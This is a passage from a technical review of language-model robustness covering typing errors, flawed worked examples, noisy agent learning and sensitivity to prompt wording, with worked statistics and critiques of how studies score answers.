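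Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning protects a model against typing errors. In Brittlebench, asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its average loss from word-level errors by only 0.4 points, from 2.8 to 2.4. Zhu and colleagues found that mistyped keys lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points without reasoning and by 14.7 points with it. They used 100 questions from each of four tests, so chance may account for some of the difference.

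Models that are accurate on clean text can still be sensitive to typing errors. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models identified what a user wanted. The most accurate model on clean text, Qwen2-7B, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy from typing errors as the newer Qwen2.5-7B. Lower-case text and missing punctuation made almost no difference. Typing errors also reduced some models' accuracy more than others' in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which concerns people who go to court without a lawyer and may have nobody to check what they type.

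### Faulty worked examples

It is harder to say what a model should do when a worked example contains a mistake, because the purpose of an example is to show a method to follow. The noisy rationales of Zhou and colleagues, with irrelevant or false steps between a correct question and a correct answer, are the classic test. Their collection has 26,391 questions on addition in base 9 and base 11, the translation of commands into symbols, and family relationships. They gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples at a time and sampled five answers to each of 300 questions per task. These are the results for base 9:

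| Worked examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 |
| Three correct examples | 46.4 |
| 2 of 10 steps irrelevant | 39.3 |
| 6 of 14 steps irrelevant | 26.6 |
| 2 of 10 steps false | 23.2 |
| 6 of 14 steps false | 6.0 |

Examples with six false steps were slightly worse than no examples. Base 9 was an extreme case because GPT-3.5 could barely do it without examples and depended on the method they showed. When the model translated commands of equal length, its accuracy fell only from 32.7 to 22.7 percent with the most false steps. Giving the model one clean example and asking it to rewrite the faulty ones to match recovered much of the lost accuracy. Combined with a vote over several answers, this raised accuracy by an average of 17.8 points.

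These results describe models from 2023 and early 2024. Stronger models rely less on examples for tasks they can already do. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half the tokens in worked mathematics examples with "XXX", Qwen2.5-72B did about as well as before. The model might still be misled by a convincing false step in an unfamiliar task. The number of bad examples also matters. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), four or five wrong examples made little difference, but 40 cut accuracy by about half on GSM8K and on a test of date calculations.

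Correct examples can also lower accuracy. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that a single good demonstration lowered reasoning models' accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16 percent. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. They then rewrote some of the sentences, for instance changing "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say", and corrected the labels. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below the level without any examples. So when accuracy falls after someone adds a faulty example, the fault isn't necessarily the cause. Testing whether it is requires a comparison with a correct version of the same example, as Zhou and colleagues did.

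### Errors that agents carry forward

An agent that keeps notes on its work can carry an error from one task into the next. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, studied agents that turn their experience into written "skills" for later use, without any change to the model's weights. The researchers introduced one of four kinds of noise while the agents were learning:

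- needless or misleading suggestions in the instructions
- irrelevant or nearly identical material among the evidence
- gaps in the record of what the agent had done, amounting to about a quarter of the text
- the result of one attempt attached to the record of another

They then froze the skills and tested the agents on new, clean tasks. With GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, learning from clean experience raised average scores by 2.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the model and the learning method. Agents that learned from noisy experience gained only 25.5 to 42.1 percent as much overall, depending on the kind of noise.

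Noise in the evidence caused the largest losses. Gaps in the records and mismatched results caused losses about as large as those from noise in the instructions and evidence, even though the agents had done the original tasks under clean conditions. In a further test on spreadsheets, agents that had learned with noise present did no better under the same noise than agents that had learned from clean experience.

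## How much the wording of a prompt changes the answer

Wording sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when someone rephrases or reformats a prompt without changing what it asks for. Published estimates range from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points, largely because researchers measured different things and scored the answers differently.

### Four measures

Suppose three models answer the same five questions under three equivalent wordings. The table lists the questions that each model gets right.

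| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Spread (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Questions with the same result throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 (80%) | 1, 2, 3, 5 (80%) | 1, 2, 4, 5 (80%) | 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 (60%) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (100%) | 1, 2, 3 (60%) | 40 | 19 | 3 of 5 |
| C | 1, 2 (40%) | 1, 2 (40%) | 1, 2 (40%) | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 |

The spread is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst wording. Testing more wordings can widen the spread but never narrow it, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of wordings. The standard deviation uses every wording and depends less on the extremes.

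Both measures are zero for Model A, although three of its five results depend on the wording. Only per-item agreement, in the last column, shows this. Model C is the worst of the three but has perfect agreement, because it always fails on the same questions. It may give a different wrong answer each time, which a measure based on correctness would not show.

The fourth measure is the rank correlation, which compares the order of the models under different wordings. Model A comes first under wordings 1 and 3, and Model B under wording 2. If *d* is the number of places a model moves between two wordings and *K* is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation is

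1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

Between wordings 1 and 2, A and B each move one place, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The correlation between wordings 1 and 3 is 1. The average over all three pairs is 0.67.

All four measures also include ordinary variation between reruns, so they need the same control as tests of typing errors.

### The first large studies

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt the same and varied the capital letters, colons, spaces, line breaks and numbering. In one of their 53 tasks, a model had to say whether a passage concerned a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. A small Llama 2 model scored 4.3 percent when colons followed the labels "passage" and "answer", and 82.6 percent without the colons. Random guessing among four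 equally common categories would score about 25 percent, so the colons seem to have pushed the model towards particular wrong categories.

Later papers usually cite the 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found with a larger Llama 2 model. The median spread was much smaller, at 7.5 points with ten formats per task. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats.

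Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers, so the researchers built FormatSpread, a tool that finds the best and worst formats with far fewer. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. In each round, it draws one value at random from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats therefore receive most of the testing, but uncertain ones are still tested sometimes. Half of the answers are used to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 51,200 answers, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the same number of answers was divided equally among the formats.

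A prompt format that suited one model often didn't suit another. In a comparison of the Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, when one model led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a second format 14 percent of the time.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of rewording instructions. They used GPT-3.5 to write more than 175 versions of the instructions for each of many tasks and removed the faulty ones by hand. They examined about 6.5 million combinations of model, instruction and question, with 20 models and 39 tasks. They used Kendall's *W* to compare the models' rankings across hundreds of instructions. *W* is 1 if every instruction puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. It was below 0.55 on all ten simple language tasks, such as writing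 a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks.

Very small edits sometimes had large and opposite effects on different models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average score of one Flan-T5 model by 28 points and raised that of a larger Flan-T5 model by 46. In generalizability theory, this is an interaction between model and wording, so treating one wording as harder than the other cannot correct for it.

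In one of the paper's most striking examples, an older OpenAI model had to say which of two words rhymed with a third. It scored 8 percent when a comma came before the two options and 85 percent when a colon did. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so a score of 8 percent suggests that the model was often doing something other than choosing between the two words, or that the scoring program did not recognise its answers.

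### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring creates much of the reported sensitivity to wording. On one reading comprehension test, the usual program counts the words an answer shares with the answer key, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the key has "50 years". On multiple-choice tests, many programs take the option to which the model gives the highest probability, instead of letting the model write an answer. This can go wrong when the prompt asks for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", because the model's natural first word is then "I".

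In one study, researchers gave seven models six tests, using 12 prompt templates for each test. A template is the fixed text into which a program inserts each question. The researchers scored the answers with conventional programs where available, and also with an LLM judge that compared each answer with the key. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different templates was 0.30 with conventional scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

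A well-designed program can score answers as well as a judge. The mathematics test used software that treats different forms of the same expression as equal, and the rankings were already stable, with a correlation of 0.96.

The objection applies to both early studies. Sclar and colleagues ranked answers by probability in most of their analysis, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many tasks. When Hua and colleagues tested a small Llama 2 chat model, scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation of its accuracy from 14 points to 1.8 and raised its average accuracy from 37 to 56 percent. They did not rerun the earlier experiments, so nobody knows how much of the 76-point spread would remain under better scoring. But the largest early figures are poor evidence of what models actually answer.

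Better scoring did not make every ranking stable. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the rank correlation for the four open-weight models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. For comparison, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four gives a correlation of 0.8. Adding three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because the two groups differed clearly in ability, which made many comparisons easy.

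To check the judge, the researchers had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each test, under all 12 templates. The students agreed closely with the judge, which supports the claim about scoring. But their marks also show how many individual results depended on the template:

| Test | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
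| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as confirmation that templates have minimal impact. Yet more than a quarter of the questions, and almost half of those from GPQA, changed between right and wrong at least once. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, 7 of the 50 questions changed. As with Model A in the invented table, gains and losses cancel out in the average.

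A person who rephrases a question once is less likely to see the result change than someone who tries all 12 templates. The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. When answers are marked right or wrong, the average disagreement between two templates is at most (1 − kappa)/2, which is about 9 percent of questions overall and 16 percent on GPQA. Some of these changes might also have occurred on a rerun, because the researchers relied on greedy decoding to make the answers repeatable, and it doesn't guarantee that.

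### Individual answers under stable averages

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this instability in 13 models, using questions that require a written answer. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers kept only those that differed enough from the original and passed two automatic checks for equal meaning. They labelled each answer to a factual question correct, incorrect or not attempted, and for mathematics they treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. These scoring methods should avoid most of the errors that rigid scoring causes.

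Rewording the questions typically moved average accuracy by no more than 5 points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. GPT-4.1 got 38.3 percent of SimpleQA questions right in their original wording, and 38.4 percent when scored by its most common result across the wordings. But the label changed on 13.9 percent of the questions, and 29.7 percent received conflicting labels across their wordings. On a test of common misconceptions, a small Qwen3 model's accuracy did not change, but the label changed on 23 percent of questions.

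Some of these changes are less serious, since a move from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a conflict. Some may also have occurred because a paraphrase changed the question's meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92 to 98 percent of the pairs, depending on the test. If 4 percent of paraphrases differed slightly in meaning, a set of five would have an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them. However, stricter checks did not alter the paper's conclusions. An earlier study of multiple-choice tests, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), found similar instability, with models giving two or more different answers to 15 to 30 percent of questions across six versions of each.

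Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering, but both were still sometimes inconsistent. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, average accuracy hid similar changes in individual answers. The same may be true in Brittlebench, where paraphrases barely lowered most models' scores.

In medicine, an unstable answer could affect a diagnosis. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions about tissue slides in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers. SlideChat, the most stable of the four, changed a quarter of its answers when the researchers varied only a sentence introducing the question. It may have made little use of the slides, since it scored 74.8 percent with them and 74.4 percent without them.

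*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) is more alarming but provides weaker evidence. Alkaeed reworded 100 medical exam questions and tested GPT-3.5, a Llama 3 model and three specialised medical models. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2 percent to 96.1 percent when the vocabulary changed and to 94.2 percent when the sentence structure changed. The other models declined by similar amounts. The paper describes these as falls in accuracy, but its formula counts valid responses, which need not be correct. Its other main scores measure how closely a response resembles the reference answer. At least one substitution also changes the meaning of the question, replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". The results are compatible with a small effect of wording on old models, but they don't show how often rewording changes medical advice.

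Similarity scores can also make a model look more consistent than it is. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average scores between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1 for answers to questions about H5N1 bird flu. Scores were high both across 30 reruns of each prompt and across five rewordings of each question. These results are encouraging, but Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can overlook a negation. For example, "give the drug" and "do not give the drug" share most of their words but have opposite meanings.

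### Results on newer models

On some tests, newer models are so accurate that prompt wording can make little difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special instructions, with an expert persona and with a fixed answer format. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 98.6 and 98.8 percent. A question can switch between right and wrong only if the model gets it wrong with one of the prompts, so at most about 2.6 percent of the questions could have switched between the best and worst prompt. If accuracy had been 50 percent with both prompts, every question could have switched.

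*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same verdict on both wordings of a moral dilemma in at least nine of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish a model that changes 2 percent of its verdicts from one that changes 20 percent.

Instructions about the form of an answer produce much larger effects. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked 13 models to answer simple questions in an exact number of words. A program counted the words, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion or on extracting an answer from the text. They collected three answers to each of 100 questions under every wording. These are the pooled results for 11 of the models, which include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning off:

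| Instruction, with N as the required number | Answers of exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

A second run of the plain instruction, "Answer using exactly N words", gave 49.2 percent, so ordinary variation between runs cannot explain a fall of 20 points. The plain instruction also did better than a clear alternative, not just the awkward "avoid" instruction. In a further test with nine models, it produced the right length 54.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N".

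The ranking also changed. With the plain instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 came first of the 11 models. With "Use no word count except N", it fell to fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. Of the pairs of models with a clear order under both instructions, 24.1 percent changed places. Closely matched models might also swap places on a rerun, but a fall from first to fifth is harder to explain that way.

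These results are compatible with the near-perfect consistency on the law test. A model that can work out the correct option usually does so however the question is phrased. Hitting an exact length was difficult for these models even with the best instruction, and the wording affected how often they managed it.

The most recent models' scores on a creative task vary widely with the wording of the prompt. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how unusual a model's descriptions of alien creatures are. Under the standard prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.26 and GPT-6 Astra 3.07. Across five other wordings, Claude ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra from 2.13 to 5.07, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude on two of the five. But each model gave only ten responses to each new wording, and responses to a request for an imaginary creature ought to vary. The wordings also differ in content. One states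 that the creature evolved on its planet, and another asks how it lives. The scores are a reason not to rank models' creativity by one prompt, but they don't show that the models treat equivalent requests differently.

### Bias for one user, noise across users

A model can give one user the same answer every time and still give a different answer to another user who words the request differently. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on genes from lung cancer patients and asked each model to pick the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. At a temperature of zero, each model's selections barely changed across ten runs of the same prompt.

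Some models selected different genes when given two similar prompts. The paper measures the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was 1.00 for Claude, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini. With lists of 20, this means that Claude picked the same 20 genes for both prompts, while GPT-5.2 picked 17 of the same genes and Gemini picked only 3.

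The two prompts differ in meaning, although the paper calls them semantically equivalent. With one, the model is supposed to use both the size of a gene's effect and the strength of the statistical evidence, while with the other it is supposed to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence only to break ties. A prompt that changes the criteria is a different instrument by the rule in Kishore's tutorial. Gemini's new list may have been a correct response to a new request, while Claude's identical lists could mean that it ignored the difference. Riasat concedes that the prompts differ in emphasis and that this may explain part of the result.

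Even so, if two scientists each gave Gemini a different one of these prompts ten times, each would see almost no variation in the answers, but they would end up with different lists.

*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between reruns and rewordings in product recommendations. It tested GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, using questions such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (customer-management software). The Jaccard index of the recommended brands averaged 0.50 to 0.61 between reruns of the same prompt and 0.29 between cosmetic rewordings, with a 95 percent interval of 0.22 to 0.36 for the rewordings. For lists of equal length, this means reruns shared about two thirds to three quarters of their brands and rewordings fewer than half. Raising the models' reasoning effort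 made almost no difference.

Unlike most studies of wording, this one also measured how much answers vary when the same prompt is rerun. The comparison is imperfect because the reruns used a different set of questions. Some of the "cosmetic" changes may also have altered the request. For example, "recommend a CRM" invites one product, while "compare top CRMs" invites several. If one answer names one brand and the other names five, they can share at most a fifth of their combined brands. The searches may also have returned different pages, in which case the wording affected the information the model received as well as how the model used it.

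Whether a wording effect counts as bias or noise depends on whose answers are included. Suppose an essay deserves 70 marks, one teacher's prompt always produces 76 and another's always produces 64. For the first teacher, the model has a bias of 6 and no variance, so the mean squared error is 36. If half of all teachers use each prompt, the same marks average 70, so the bias is zero and the variance is 36. The mean squared error is still 36.

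When different wordings shift the answer in the same direction, part of the resulting error is bias rather than variance. If the correct mark is 70 and two prompts produce 76 and 64, the average is correct and all the error is variance. If the second prompt produced 72 instead of 64, the average would be 74. The mean squared error would be 20, of which 16 would come from bias and 4 from variance.

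A school that made every teacher use the first prompt would remove the differences between teachers, but every essay like this one would receive 6 marks too many. Rerunning the prompt would not reveal the error, so the school would have to try other wordings or compare the marks with a trusted examiner's. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different measures for different users. A developer who will build one template into a product needs to know how well the model does with its best template, while a company releasing a model to the public needs its average over many wordings.

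## Why equivalent wordings receive different answers

People read "What is the capital of Peru?" and "Name the capital of Peru" as the same request, but a language model receives them as different strings of tokens, and nothing in pretraining requires it to treat them alike.

### Phrasing and continuation

Two equivalent wordings may have different likely continuations in the pretraining text. "What is the capital of Peru?" may resemble a quiz, where "Lima" comes next. "Name the capital of Peru" may resemble a worksheet, where the next line is "Name the capital of Chile". The model therefore learns the probability of "Lima" after each wording from partly different texts. Fine-tuning on questions and answers raises both probabilities, but not necessarily by the same amount.

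If this explanation is right, models should do better with wordings that resemble common text. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found that prompts with lower perplexity, meaning text that is more probable according to the model, generally performed better over a wide range of tasks.

In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) tested how word frequency affects accuracy on school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each problem ten times in more common words and ten times in rarer words. The researchers used word frequencies to estimate how common each version was, then selected the most and least common. They kept a problem only if three annotators all agreed that both versions meant the same as the original, which left 738 pairs. Accuracy rose from 63.6 percent with the rarer wording to 71.5 percent with the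 more common wording for DeepSeek-V3, from 60.7 to 68.7 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 80.5 to 88.8 for Llama 3.3-70B.

Rare words often come in complicated sentences, and that complexity could be the real cause of the difference. The rarer versions of the mathematics problems had a reading level about two school grades higher. But in a parallel test on translation, common wording also did better among 144 pairs whose sentences were equally complex by one grammatical measure. Both versions were also artificial, so the common wording may only have lowered accuracy less than the rare wording did. Zhu and colleagues measured 95 percent accuracy for the same Llama model on 100 problems from this collection in their original form, although the problems and scoring may differ.

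Familiarity is at best a partial explanation. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which traces models' errors to their training in text prediction, found that the probability of the input often had little or no effect on accuracy. The probability of the correct answer mattered more. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same pattern in OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The model had to decode messages in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With the same rule, its accuracy was 92 percent when the decoded message was highly probable text and 47 percent when it was improbable.

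Mizrahi and colleagues found that replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one Flan-T5 model and raised that of a larger one. Familiarity cannot easily explain this either, because models of the same family learn from much the same text, so the same words should be familiar to both.

### How far apart paraphrases lie inside a model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause inside the model. A model converts a prompt into lists of numbers called hidden states, which it transforms layer by layer until it can compute a score for each possible next token. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for two paraphrases at some layer, and let π(*y* | *h*) be the probability that the next token is *y*. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near one point, gives

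log π(*y* | *h*₁) − log π(*y* | *h*₀) = ∇log π(*y* | *h*₀) · (*h*₁ − *h*₀) + remainder

The left side is the change in the token's log probability when one paraphrase replaces the other. On the right, the gradient ∇log π gives the rate at which the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The dot product multiplies each rate by the actual change in that number and adds up the results. The remainder is small if the two hidden states are close.

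Without the remainder, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of the change:

|change in log probability| ≤ length of the gradient × distance between *h*₀ and *h*₁

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. If the paraphrases are 2 apart, the limit is 1. A difference of (1.2, 1.6) points the same way as the gradient and reaches the limit, multiplying the token's probability by about 2.7. A difference of (1.6, −1.2) is just as long but leaves the probability unchanged, because the effects of its two components cancel. A large distance can therefore change the output greatly, but does not always do so. As with rounding differences, even a large change alters the most probable answer only if it puts another option ahead.

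Liu and Chu measured these quantities in 11 models with up to 4 billion weights, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. Liu and Chu also trained an image classifier for comparison, and it mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together until its final stage. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them.

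The measurements do not fully support this conclusion. For the image classifier, the researchers rescaled every list of numbers to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They did not do this for the language model, since the distance there reached 70, and it may have grown partly because the numbers grew. A straight-line approximation is also least reliable over long distances, so a limit that ignores the remainder is not guaranteed to hold.

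Another problem is that some templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter more likely as the next token, while others present only the question and options. This difference may help explain why, in nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. Hua and colleagues' objection to scoring options by their probability also applies here.

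In a more direct test, Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's hidden state with that of its paraphrase and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed between the two wordings by an average of 2.49 without intervention, or a 12-fold difference in probability. The gap fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. This shows that the wording affects the answer through the hidden states. But copying part of one computation into another should make the results more alike however far apart the hidden states were, so the experiment is weak evidence that this distance causes the gap.

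### Wording as information

Some rewordings change what a sensible reader would answer. "How do plants eat?" suggests a younger audience than "Explain photosynthesis", so a model that gives the two users different explanations is responding appropriately to the wording.

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a prompt's emphasis shifts answers in a predictable direction. Three small models labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or left the matter open. One prompt was neutral, and the other three each emphasised one of the three relations. Qwen3-4B's label changed across the four prompts on 24 percent of the pairs. It correctly labelled 81 percent of the contradictions with the neutral prompt, 97 percent when the prompt emphasised contradiction and 54 percent when it emphasised uncertainty.

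The direction of these changes shows that the model responded to the content of the instruction, but not that every response was reasonable. An emphasis on uncertainty can justify more care with borderline cases, but it does not turn a plain contradiction into an open question. The effects were weaker and less consistent when prompts instead framed a question requiring several facts as a comparison or a chain of reasoning. Kim and colleagues wrote the prompts to differ in emphasis, so their results cannot show how much of the variation between ordinary paraphrases comes from such differences.

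A study of robots comes closer to separating changes of meaning from changes of wording. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. One of them, OpenVLA, succeeded in 85.6 percent of trials with the instruction it had been trained on and 47.6 percent with a paraphrase. An LLM judge had approved all the paraphrases, but one of the researchers later decided that 78 of 240 changed the task. When the team excluded the paraphrases that failed this second check, the drop in success stayed within the margin of error of the original estimate. Changes in meaning were therefore common but don't explain the drop. Unfamiliar wording is a better explanation in this extreme case, because OpenVLA had been trained on only one phrasing of each task.

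### Average performance and stability

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, propose that vague prompts are unstable because they leave a model more ways to interpret the request. They took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of its 11 scores and fitted a line:

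mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The predicted mean would be 88 for an instruction with a standard deviation of 5 points and 72 for one with a standard deviation of 20. The standard deviation statistically accounts for 70 percent of the differences in the means.

Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but occasional failures could produce much of it. If ten answers score 90 and an eleventh scores 20, the mean falls from 90 to 84 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 20. The scoring may also have exaggerated the spread, because the judge had instructions to use the whole scale and to give different scores to answers that differed only slightly.

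Many of the variants were not equivalent either. Only some were plain paraphrases or changes of style, while others added irrelevant background, typing errors or deliberate vagueness. The judge scored every answer against the original instruction, so an answer that suited a vaguer prompt could lose marks for missing a detail that the prompt had left out. The correlation makes it reasonable to expect stable answers where a model does well, but it does not show that improving a prompt's average score will make the answers more stable.

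The researchers tested their explanation with a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to prompts. On programming tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the mean rose from 77.2 to 83.2. On creative writing, the standard deviation fell by about half, but the mean also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. Clearer instructions resolve ambiguity if they state what the user wants. In one example, however, the program turns a request for a Python function that sorts a list into a request for a particular method, QuickSort. The answers agree more because the program made a choice the user had left open.

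### Averaging over several prompts

Another remedy is to ask the same question in several wordings and combine the answers. Li and colleagues give the formula for a simple average of *K* answers, on the assumption that their random errors are independent:

expected squared error = (average bias of the wordings)² + average variance / *K*

Averaging over more wordings shrinks the second term, but it shrinks the first only if the wordings produce errors in different directions. For the essay that deserved 70 marks, averaging the prompts that gave 76 and 64 would produce the correct mark, but averaging those that gave 76 and 72 would produce 74.

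For the robots, Li and colleagues used the proposed movement closest to all the others instead of an average. Averaging could be dangerous, because a movement halfway between reaching around an object from the left and from the right would hit the object. Each success rate in the table comes from 250 trials with OpenVLA.

| Source of the movement | Success |
|---|---|
| The training instruction | 85.6% |
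| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| The most central of three paraphrases' movements | 53.2% |
| The most central of four random samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| The most central of four movements, one from the training instruction | 68.8% |

Combining samples from one paraphrase helped, so some of the error was random. But most of the loss remained, which suggests that the paraphrases shared a bias. On a related model, using four instructions cost 2.98 times as much as using one.

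Chat models have learned from far more varied instructions, so different wordings of a prompt may share less bias. A majority vote among the answers can still reduce accuracy if each wording usually produces a wrong answer. If five wordings each independently had a 70 percent chance of producing the right answer, the vote would be right 84 percent of the time, but at 40 percent each it would be right only 32 percent of the time.

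Averaging is more dependable for measuring a model's typical performance. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied how to allocate a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, the general knowledge test. The best approach was to add new questions until they ran out, then repeat the questions in other wordings. When more calls were available, this roughly halved the error in the estimated score compared with using one wording throughout. Individual answers remain as sensitive to wording as before, so the better estimate does not help a user who asks once.

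### Training on many wordings

Training can address a model's lack of familiarity with certain wordings. Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA about an hour of further training on the same demonstrations with paraphrased instructions. Before this training, paraphrasing an instruction lowered the model's performance by 38 points; afterward, it raised performance by 2. A control model that received the same training with only the original instructions still lost 32 points, so the improvement came from the new wordings rather than the additional training. The improvement extended to phrasings left out of the training. The model also relied on its instructions as much as before, so it had not become consistent by ignoring them.

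The results are less impressive when language models face new tasks as well as new wordings. In the University of Potsdam master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared several training methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The training data contained about 417,000 examples from 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates. The tests used 11 other datasets. One training run took six to ten hours, using one high-end graphics processor for the small models and four for the large ones. The whole project used 3,000 processor-hours.

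Mixing the templates at random gave the best accuracy on three of the four models but did not reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent. Sadrieh traces part of the problem to conflicts between templates during training. Each template produces a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the model's weights. For 57 percent of the weights in Llama 3.2-1B, at least two templates produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

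To reduce these conflicts, Sadrieh developed a method called Prompt-TIES. It discards the smallest fifth of each template's proposed changes to the model's weights. For each weight, it then totals the remaining increases and decreases separately and averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If three templates proposed changes of +3, +2 and −1 to a weight, ordinary training would use their average of 1.33, while Prompt-TIES would leave out the −1 and use 2.5.

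This method and a close variant roughly halved the variance across templates for individual questions in the two small models. They had no such advantage in the 8-billion-weight models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights to save computation. The measure leaves out questions that a model gets wrong with every template, so a method could lower the variance by making the model always fail questions it used to answer correctly some of the time. Accuracy therefore matters too, and it fell somewhat on the small Llama model but not on the small Qwen model.

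Other methods in the comparison add a penalty to the training objective. A consistency penalty discourages the model from assigning different output probabilities to the same example in different templates. On the Llama models, it produced closer agreement on the training tasks but had no advantage on new ones. On both Qwen models, it did worse than training with only the first template for each dataset.

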